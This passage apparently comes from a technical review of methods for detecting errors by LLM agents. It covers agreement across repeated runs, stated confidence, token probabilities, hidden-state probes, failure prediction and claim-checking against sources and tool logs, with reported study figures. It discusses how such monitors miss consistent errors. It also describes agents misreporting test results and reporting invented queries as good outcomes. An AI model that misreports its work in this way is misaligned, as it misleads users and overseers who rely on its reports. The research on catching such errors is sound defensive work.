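Three agreeing runs are also weak evidence about any single question. A model that gives a particular answer half the time will give it in all three runs one time in eight. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed agreement is within √(ln(2/δ)/2k) of the model's true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of runs. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.78 for three runs, which barely narrows down the true rate, and 0.43 for ten.

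### Gemini's shared wrong answers

The study attributes Gemini's small gain to a high ratio of consistent errors to questions it got right despite varied runs. But by the study's own counts, this ratio is higher for Claude and GPT-5, which gained more. A better explanation is that the counts measure whether runs took the same actions, whereas the filter compares their answers. When three Gemini runs agreed on an answer, it was wrong about 27% of the time, which amounts to 17 of every 100 questions in the whole set. Only 9 of every 100 were consistent errors by the action-based count, so Gemini must often have reached the same wrong answer through different actions.

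Comparing routes would have worked much better for Gemini. Its accuracy was 86.5% on the 122 questions (61% coverage) where it took at most two routes in ten runs. However, this method requires ten runs instead of three, and nobody could have known in advance which comparison would suit which model.

### Counting consistent errors

The study defines a consistent error as a question on which a model takes at most two different action sequences in ten runs and its majority answer is wrong. These errors occurred on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, and made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared single answers, with consistent errors making up a larger share of stronger models' errors.

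The count depends on how the study marks answers. It accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it, ignoring capitalization, but it rejects "Pasek and Paul" because the reference has "Pasek & Paul". One person reviewed the 52 consistent errors on the hardest questions and judged about 30% of them to be correct answers in a different form.

These marking errors reversed a result. Under the original rule, three of the four models appeared less accurate on hard questions when their runs were consistent than when they varied. Under a looser rule that accepts answers sharing enough words with the reference, all four were 9 to 16 points more accurate when their runs were consistent. The true rate of consistent errors is therefore probably somewhat lower than 5.5% to 10%. The original rule can also accept wrong answers, since it passes an answer that lists several people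 if one of them is right.

### Agreement and stated confidence

Repeating a run takes much more compute than asking the agent how sure it is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* compared the two methods on 100 of the questions, with five runs per question. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after every run.

| Model | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
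| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence did no better than agreement alone. However, the study tried only one way of asking for confidence, and stated confidence did much better in *Last Step Matters*. So the result shows that agreement can beat a poor confidence report, but not that it beats confidence reports in general.

Agreement between runs can be an artifact of the sampling settings. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs because the provider's service did not fully apply the temperature setting. The study had to change a second sampling setting to get varied runs. Without that change, a harness that relies on agreement would measure near-perfect agreement and hold back almost nothing.

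### Agents that write code

A wrong bug fix can be harder to recognise than a wrong trivia answer, and a bug can have many correct fixes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. On 19 of the bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed the project's tests. The same happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

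Comparing runs is less likely to catch these failures if the wrong fixes are alike. Mehta describes them as nearly identical. GPT-5's failed fixes for the same bug scored 0.85 on similarity in meaning, compared with 0.53 for fixes to different bugs. But fixes for one bug usually change the same part of the program, so they should be more alike than unrelated fixes even if they don't share a mistake. The text of the failed fixes for the same bug also had an overlap score of only 0.27.

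Comparing the text of fixes across runs would therefore flag many of the wrong fixes, but it would also flag correct ones. Claude's fixes, for example, passed the tests most often, in 65% of runs, yet were the least similar from run to run. Counting steps can't replace this comparison, because variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to variation in the commands or the fixes.

### Agents that serve customers

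*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* covers tasks in which the agent's changes to a system matter more than its final answer. It tested five models, GPT-4o mini and four open-weight ones, on four datasets. One has 200 tasks in which the agent calls functions over several turns. The other three come from τ²-bench, where a second model plays the customer of a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) or a telecom company (114). The agent ran each task once at temperature 0, as the reference, and three more times at 0.7. The reference run counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's own checks, such as a check of the database's final state.

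No consistency measure worked for every model and task. The trajectory equivalence rate had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC of action-set consistency ranged from 0.22 to 0.85. First-action consistency usually had an AUROC close to 0.5 on the customer-service tasks, because most runs start with a message to the customer.

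Many of these figures are imprecise. The 0.87 is based on 13 failed runs, and its 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 0.98. With intervals this wide, the data rarely show which measure is best for a given model and dataset.

The trajectory equivalence rate also predicts failure only slightly better than the number of turns in the reference run. Longer runs fail more often, and in the results of *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, turn count has an AUROC of about 0.66, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and customer-service dataset. The trajectory equivalence rate averages 0.68, but it needs three extra runs and a judge, which counting turns does not.

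Some of the worst results arise because failed runs partly agree with each other. The table compares pairs of runs on the customer-service tasks.

| Pair of runs | Share judged to have the same outcome | Similarity in the order of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| One succeeds, one fails | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Both fail | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Agreement between runs is a good sign when a model usually succeeds, because it then comes mostly from pairs of successful runs. When the model usually fails, much of the agreement comes from repeated failure. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, where its equivalence rate did badly. Qwen2.5-7B, whose figure for action sets was 0.22, failed all four runs on 31 of the 50 airline tasks. An engineer should therefore know roughly how often an agent succeeds before treating agreement as reassuring.

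The judge also makes mistakes. In a check against the shop and airline databases, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs. Its accuracy is unknown for the pairs that cause the most trouble, those in which both runs fail. The check leaves them out because the database test cannot show whether both runs failed in the same way.

### The path that successful runs share

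A harness can compare a run with past successful runs instead of with the agent's other runs. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 long tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The Jaccard overlap between this list and the tools in a new run measures how closely the run's choice of tools matches that of successful runs.

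In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some of its three runs and failed on others. Comparing those runs holds the model and the task constant. Lee could build a list of common tools for 488 of the combinations, and in these, overlap with the list was 0.06 higher on average for successful runs than for failed ones. The difference is statistically clear but small. Successful runs had the higher overlap in only 59.8% of the combinations, compared with about half expected by chance.

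The difference also appeared late. It was indistinguishable from zero halfway through the run and only 0.015 after three quarters. This fits other evidence that early differences between runs are poor predictors of failure. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agreement at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps and recommends monitoring those steps, but runs often diverge early and still succeed.

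Lee argues that leaving the path causes failure. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 23 percentage points. But an agent whose run has already gone wrong for another reason may also call unusual tools to recover, which would produce the same late difference. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could cause both the deviation and the failure, and proposes an experiment to test this.

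Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the path at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that a restarted run keeps to the path as closely as successful runs do, whereas an ordinary new run in these combinations succeeds about 49% of the time. The estimate also covers only tasks that the model sometimes solves. The model failed every time in 65% of all combinations, where a restart would probably have achieved little.

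The method needs several successful runs of the same task, so it suits routine work better than new requests. It works less well when a task has several good solutions, because the common list then contains only the tools they share. It also records only the names of tools, so it would give a perfect score to the run with the wrong kettle.

### Actions that cannot be repeated

All these comparisons assume that the agent can restart from the same state. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands. Running a booking agent three times may buy three tickets. The runs are also not independent, because each one starts with the changes made by the last. In the backup example, the agent deletes the restore points in the first run, then finds plenty of disk space in the second and reports that all is well.

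One solution is to give every run its own copy of the system. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) compares several runs of agents that operate a desktop, and notes that virtual machines can save a state and duplicate it. Runs that use the same email account, cloud storage or shopping cart can still interfere with each other, because these are outside the virtual machine. Simulated tools avoid this problem, but the quality of the comparison then depends on the quality of the simulation.

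The alternative is to compare proposed actions before the harness carries them out. At each step, the harness samples several proposals from the model, compares them and runs at most one. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for agents that click and type on a screen, where actions are often irreversible, and uses a model to choose among the proposals.

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, compared the spread of proposals in failed and successful runs. They used a small model to group proposals with the same meaning, then calculated for each step the entropy of the groups (as in semantic entropy) and the margin between the shares of the two largest groups. If four of five proposals cancel an order and the fifth opens its details page, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Failed runs had higher entropy and smaller margins than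 successful ones.

Voting on each step gave mixed results. On 165 web tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one proposal per step to 43.2% with ten, and twenty brought no further gain. On 300 longer tasks, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues suspect that the grouping failed to merge equivalent actions, which split the vote. Using disagreement to decide when to ask another model to choose worked better. This method succeeded on 47.9% of the first set and 32.0% of the second, compared with 42.4% and 20.2% for voting with five proposals, although its thresholds were the ones that worked best on those same tasks.

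Agreement on the next action predicts the outcome of a whole run less well. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested this on GPT-4o mini's airline tasks by sampling five new proposals at each of 647 decision points in recorded runs, without carrying any out. The best resulting score had an AUROC of 0.59. Comparing complete runs on the same tasks did only slightly better, at 0.65, and 12 successful runs are too few to tell which method is better.

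How similar two proposals look is not a reliable guide to whether they have the same effect, so a harness can use a model to predict the result of each proposal and compare the predictions. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) tested this for phone apps. When the predictions were made with a method called Code2Image, accuracy kept improving up to 16 proposals. When they were written as text, further proposals helped less because the predictions became harder to tell apart as their number grew.

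These comparisons don't catch errors that the model makes in every run. If the model in the backup example misreads "active" every time, all five proposals will contain the same delete command, the margin will be 1, and the harness will run the command.

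## Confidence reports and signals inside the model

Some scores need only one run, which avoids the cost and risk of repeating it. An engineer can prompt the model to estimate how likely it is to have succeeded, read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its actions, or train a classifier on the numbers it computes internally. Prompting for an estimate works with any model, but training the classifier requires the model's weights, which providers of closed models do not release.

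### Three scores from a single run

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested two ways for a model to assess its own run. For stated confidence, the model reads the transcript up to its last action, answers yes or no to whether the run succeeded, and gives the probability that its answer is right. "Yes, 0.8" counts as 80% confidence in success and "No, 0.8" as 20%. This method needs only the model's text. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models tend to state high, round numbers and that training on human preferences may reinforce this tendency.

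The other method, P(True), asks the model to answer "True" or "False" and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, so it needs access to token probabilities. If the probability of "True" is 0.7, the model will usually reply "True", but the score also reflects its uncertainty. Both methods take one extra pass over the transcript.

The third score uses the token probabilities of the action itself, which the model already computes, so it needs no extra model call. Suppose a tool call has four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99. The probability of the whole call is their product, 0.58. Longer calls tend to have lower products, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.87 here. But averaging reduces the effect of a single doubtful token, and that token may be the order number the action depends on.

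Token probabilities measure how predictable an action is, not whether it is right. A harmless message can have a low probability because the model could have worded it in many ways. An error the model makes consistently has a high probability, which is also why repeated samples agree on it.

### Combining the steps

Token probabilities give one score per step, so an engineer needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the four steps of run A score 0.98, 0.55, 0.97 and 0.98, and those of run B score 0.85, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.83. Run A looks safer by the mean (0.87 against 0.85) and the last step (0.98 against 0.83), but run B looks safer by the minimum (0.83 against 0.55). Using the minimum makes sense if one bad step can ruin the task.

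The table shows how well four rules predicted success in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, using the geometric mean within each step. The figures are AUROCs.

| Rule | GPT-4o mini, shop | GPT-4o mini, telecom | Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | MiniMax-M3, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Last step | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

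For GPT-4o mini, the minimum is the best of the four rules on the shop tasks and the worst on the telecom tasks, where failed runs usually look more confident than successful ones. The method used to score each step also matters, since using the product instead of the geometric mean raises Qwen3.5-9B's telecom figure for the mean rule from 0.34 to 0.73.

Some of these reversals are noise, because the datasets are small. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, but only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. Run length may also contribute, because the minimum tends to fall as a run covers more steps and so partly measures length. In any case, an engineer would have to choose the rule using labelled runs of the same model on the same kind of task.

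The self-assessments were more dependable, though not everywhere. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models on the function-calling tasks, but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Taking the best score of each type for every model and dataset gives an average AUROC of 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for comparing actions across runs. Token probabilities did worse than self-assessment even though this method favours them, since they had a dozen or more variants and self-assessment had two. Self-assessment is therefore a sensible first choice when three extra runs are impractical, although stated confidence was close to guessing on the trivia questions in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*.

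### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

The chance that a whole run succeeds depends on how errors at different steps are related, as well as on the confidence in each step. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 95%, and the task succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently, multiplying their confidences gives the run's success rate, which is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten steps always succeed or fail together, the run succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds 50% of the time.

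For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact probability that both succeed:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Calibration at each step determines the average success rates but not ρ. Multiplying the step probabilities always gives the probability that every step succeeds if each one is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. An agent's confidence in a step may differ from this conditional probability because the agent may have missed an earlier error.

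Lin and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it did not move the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would complete them without a wrong step. The actual figure was 62%, because errors clustered in the same runs.

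Overconfidence has the opposite effect, and it compounds across steps. If an agent reports 95% confidence in each step but is right only 90% of the time, ten independent steps will all succeed 35% of the time instead of the predicted 60%. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per question grew to 36 to 53 points for the chain. In the one condition where errors were correlated, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the final error as the correlation did.

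The product is also valid only if one failed step makes the whole run fail, but agents often retry a failed search or undo an edit. It is simpler to ask at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, then compare those forecasts with the outcomes.

### Forecasts made during a run

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to measure how well calibrated such forecasts are. It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint, such as every step, with the run's final outcome, then computes the ordinary expected calibration error over all the pairs.

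In the tests, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 trivia questions in at most six steps each, while Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B attempted ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The baseline was a formula that used only the step number and the success rates of other runs.

| Model and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number |
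|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, trivia | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

Stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step-number baseline. Gemini's stated confidence ranked the checkpoints better than the baseline did, but its calibration was far worse. The calibration comparison is partly unfair because the baseline was fitted to past outcomes, while the models had no such data. The baseline ranked checkpoints well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, so the late checkpoints belong mostly to runs that will fail. But it gives all runs at the same step the same score, so it cannot distinguish those that will fail from those that will succeed. Stated confidence may therefore still be useful for comparing runs at the same step. The baseline's results do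 show that a monitor should take the step number into account.

Averaging over all steps also hid Qwen2.5-32B's shift from underconfidence to overconfidence during the runs. Its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Such errors can cancel out when early and late forecasts share a bin. If a bin holds 100 early and 100 late forecasts of 70%, and 80 of the early ones and 60 of the late ones come true, its average error is zero. Correcting Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts with a single formula fitted to all steps cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged.

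All four models were more overconfident late in the run than early on. In the last ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 42 points too high and Llama's were 83 points too high. An engineer who wants to halt runs that are failing should therefore check calibration separately at each stage and record whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

Confidence in individual actions was also of little use as a warning. At the first wrong step of a household run, the two models were on average 86% and 84% confident in the action. Fewer than 11% of those runs succeeded.

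### Better calibration without better discrimination

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from a Princeton University team that tests agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Discrimination, the ability to tell tasks the agent will solve from those it won't, has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

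An invented example shows how calibration can improve while discrimination declines. An older model solves 90% of easy tasks, on which it states 100% confidence, and 30% of hard tasks, on which it states 80%. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it is overconfident by 30 points on average, but its AUROC is 0.81 because it is less confident on hard tasks. A newer model solves 95% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, and states 85% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

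Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they recalibrated Llama's forecasts on the household tasks. The correction turned nearly every forecast into 11%, the average success rate over all checkpoints. The TC-ECE fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.50.

### Probes that read hidden states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Hidden states can contain information that is missing from the model's text. For example, Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that hidden states encode what type of error a model is making. A probe is a small classifier used to look for such information.

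Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect wrong tool calls in this way:

1. Have the model make several hundred tool calls for which the correct call is known, and label each one right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden state z at the last token of each call, at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, p(error) = σ(w·z + b), where σ converts any number to a probability. Training finds one weight in w for each number in z, plus the constant b.
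4. Measure the result on calls that the probe did not see in training.

The probe adds almost no computation, but it needs labelled calls and access to the model's internals. Serving software can restrict that access even when the model is open. The fast software that Yeats and colleagues used exposed only the last layer, so they passed each finished call through a second, slower copy of the model.

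The researchers collected 750 calls from each of 18 open models and dropped the least accurate models. Most probes on the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80, and probes did better on models with 70 billion parameters than on those with about 8 billion. Scores computed from token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.80 on the large models and 0.62 on the small ones. Probes usually worked best in the middle to late layers. An earlier study of three models, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), had used only the last layer.

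However, a probe can score well by recognising hard requests. The models got about 95% of the Python calls right but far fewer of the Java and JavaScript ones. Based on the study's counts for Llama 3.3 70B, a detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.77. Each test set contained only about 20 to 37 wrong calls.

Yeats and colleagues also tested how well the probes transfer. When they trained the probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented tools, the AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models. The difference between programming languages could have helped here too. A second dataset avoids that problem because it contains only Python calls. Probes trained and tested on it to find wrong values of the right type reached an AUROC of about 0.92 or more, but probes for the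 same errors peaked at only 0.70 to 0.75 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A company would therefore probably need to label some of its own agent's calls.

The false alarm rate is also high. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on the largest models and 50% to 60% on the smaller ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, a probe on a large model would catch 90 of them and raise about 306 false alarms, so less than a quarter of the calls it flagged would be wrong.

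Probes do not always beat simpler scores. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested three open models on multi-step office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Under ordinary conditions, their probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70. The average entropy of the tool call's tokens, which needs no training, reached 0.72 to 0.80, although none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Detection was harder for these probes than for those of Yeats and colleagues because they used only the last layer just before the model wrote the call and were trained on only about 340 steps per model. They also transferred unreliably to conditions different from those in training.

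### A detector that uses attention

Another type of detector uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. One detector for tool calls treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as the links between them. It then uses spectral analysis to summarise the network's structure in a few numbers. One of these, smoothness, reflects how much the model's internal values differ between strongly linked tokens. The detector flags the call when one of these numbers crosses a threshold.

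A single threshold on smoothness at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls, a recall of 98.2%. High recall alone doesn't show that a detector is useful, since flagging every call gives a recall of 100%. A more balanced setting had a recall of 86.1% and a precision of 81.0%, so about one alarm in five was false.

That precision depends on how common hallucinations are, and they made up 20% to 22% of calls in a comparison of several models. If the balanced setting's figures apply at that rate, the detector flags about 5% of sound calls. For an agent that hallucinates in 2% of calls, the same detector would have a precision of about 25%.

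The method needs no labelled training data, but an engineer still needs labelled calls to choose the layer, measure and threshold. For Mistral 7B, the best single measure was the entropy at layer 3, near the input. Like a probe, the detector needs access to the model's internals.

### Predicting that a run will fail

A probe can also be trained to predict, partway through a run, whether the run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why high scores for such predictions can be misleading. In its example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every attempt the same score.

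Researchers trained probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes read the hidden state after the first, third, fifth or tenth turn. When successful attempts were compared only with failed attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The software project the agent was working on could be identified from the hidden states, sometimes perfectly, so they contained plenty of information about the task but little about how the run would end. For the first model, the data rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more but not a weaker signal.

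Most AUROC figures for whole runs, including those for P(True) and for agreement between runs, also pool different tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty. A score that tracks difficulty can still help a company decide which tasks to give to a stronger model or a person, but it is a poor basis for stopping a particular run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping suspicious runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only if the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

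Failures become easier to predict as a run goes on. For the same programming agents, a predictor using observable behaviour, such as error messages and repeated actions, reached a within-task AUROC of 0.66, but only once the run was complete.

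## Checking claims against sources and tool results

Agreement scores, confidence reports and probes all draw on the model that may have made the error. If an agent misreports a test result in every sample, the log of the test run still contains the right result, because the test software wrote it. Comparing the report with the log can expose a consistent error that resampling would miss.

Checking a claim against evidence only works if the evidence is independent of the model. A summary that the agent wrote earlier in the run may contain the same mistake as the claim. Asking another model to check the claim from memory is not a good substitute. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that rated claims from memory alone had a macro F1 (the average F1 across the possible ratings) of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Giving them curated evidence helped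 more than using smarter models.

### Checking a test report

Suppose an agent fixes a bug and reports that all 14 tests passed and that the fix also works on Windows. The last line of the log reads "12 passed, 2 skipped". A checker works in three steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. Find the source passage or tool result that bears on each claim.
3. Decide whether that evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.

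| Claim | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There are 14 tests | 12 + 2 = 14 | Supported |
| Every test passed | 2 tests did not run | Contradicted |
| The fix works on Windows | None | Not addressed |

A search for matching words would get the first two claims wrong, because the number 14 does not appear in the log but the word "passed" does. Many checkers therefore use a language model for the third step. The three verdicts come from FEVER, an early benchmark of claims about Wikipedia, and have since become standard, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026).

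The split can introduce errors. If the agent had written that 12 tests passed on Linux, a careless split might drop "on Linux" and produce a broader claim than the agent made. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore tests whether each claim keeps its qualifiers, makes its references explicit and adds nothing new.

### FActScore and SAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made claim-by-claim checking a standard way to evaluate long answers. It split model-written biographies of 183 people into short statements with one piece of information each, then computed the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict per sentence would have hidden much of the detail.

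Min and colleagues also automated the procedure, and the automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. This agreement doesn't show that the automated procedure judges individual claims accurately, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements cancel out in an average. An engineer needs that accuracy to block a particular false claim.

SAFE, published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with web search. As *PASS-FC* (2025) describes it, SAFE splits an answer into self-contained facts, drops those irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with a series of Google queries. Web search covers more topics than Wikipedia, but its results are short extracts that often lack context. For example, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that repetitive extracts led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

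### Truth and faithfulness

A claim is true if it matches the world, and faithful if the agent's context supports it. Suppose an agent runs the tests, sees 14 passes, edits the code again and then reports the 14 passes as the current result. If the last edit broke something, the report is faithful to the log but false. If the agent never runs the tests and reports that they all pass, the report may be true, but nothing in the context supports it.

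Min and colleagues found a real case of the first kind. PerplexityAI repeated a Wikipedia sentence that credited the filmmaker Sajid Nadiadwala with various awards for *Kick*, although a table correctly listed only one.

Models can be good at staying faithful to supplied documents and worse at answering correctly from memory, or the reverse. In Google benchmark results reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally faithful to supplied documents, at 69.6% and 69.0%, but on questions answered from memory, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Gemini 76.4%. A checker that reads only the context can test faithfulness, but it needs a second, up-to-date source to test truth.

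### How accurate grounding checkers are

A grounding checker decides whether a document supports a claim. The main public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labeled test claims from 11 datasets. It supplies the claim and the document, so it mostly tests the third step. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Guessing scores 50%.

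By mid-November 2026, the best published checker had scored 79.45%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that asks three models questions and counts a contradiction only if two agree. The difference is far too small to rank the two. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

The system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% but caught only 66.6%. The gap in catching unsupported claims was widest on news summaries that were mostly right but contained a wrong detail. The full system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the single model caught 21. More than half of the extra correct verdicts came from reading the summary one sentence at a time.

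Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many false alarms there are. In RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. The system flagged 90.8% of these (about 1,150) but also flagged 15.1% of the supported claims (about 2,280), so about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

Small models can learn the task. In *MARCH* (2026), training raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 55% to 75% on a different set of tests.

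### Answers based on tool results

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested the situation in the test-report example, where the agent calls the right tool and then misreports the result. They changed either the tool result or the answer in dialogues with tool calls, so they knew exactly which words were wrong. They also added unedited answers from four small models. The table shows F1 for locating the wrong words in 11,606 test cases.

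| Detector | Contradicts the tool result | Adds unsupported content | Offers or claims an action no tool can perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt only | 52.8 | 66.8 | 76.9 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompt only | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 |

All four detectors had the most trouble locating contradictions, such as a false claim that "all 14 tests passed". Training on matching data helped a very small model beat much larger ones, but part of that advantage may come from patterns that the editing process left in the data. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the examples in the last column originally ended with an offer that began "Would you like". They removed this pattern and another based on answer length, but others may remain.

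Of 2,155 faulty answers that small models produced without any editing, 32.7% left out something the user needed, making omission the most common type of error. For example, if 12 tests passed and two were skipped, an agent that reports only "12 tests passed" makes no false claim but leaves out the skipped tests. To catch omissions, a checker must also list what the user needs from the tool result and look for it in the answer. GPT-5.4-mini detected omissions with an F1 of only 37.8.

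### Where a tool call's arguments came from

An answer can accurately report a tool result that came from a bad query. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked a factory agent about defects at a bonding station. The agent queried an identifier it had invented, got no rows back, and reported excellent quality. Checking that report against the empty result would find no contradiction. Over 72 calls with free-text parameters, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

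A checker should therefore also check where each argument came from. The MARCO system requires each value to appear in the user's messages, so it rejects correct values that came from a tool. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a more flexible system, ProvenanceGuard, which uses a model to search the user's request and earlier tool results for evidence supporting each argument. The evidence need not contain the exact value. For example, two months of rent at $850 supports a value of $1,700. ProvenanceGuard exempts arguments that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, but still checks the recipient's address.

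In 62 runs of office tasks that contained a wrong action, ProvenanceGuard missed an average of 18.7% across 11 models, while a single-prompt check of whether the action was right missed 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also intervened in 13.0% of successful runs, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. These figures cover ProvenanceGuard's checks of the tool and the interpretation of the request as well as the arguments, and the runs averaged only about two steps.

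Longer runs make the source harder to find. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car rental agent that used a correct vehicle ID from a search result as an argument. The result was 8,560 characters long, but the judges assessing the argument saw only the first 1,000, which did not include the ID. All four judges rejected the argument.

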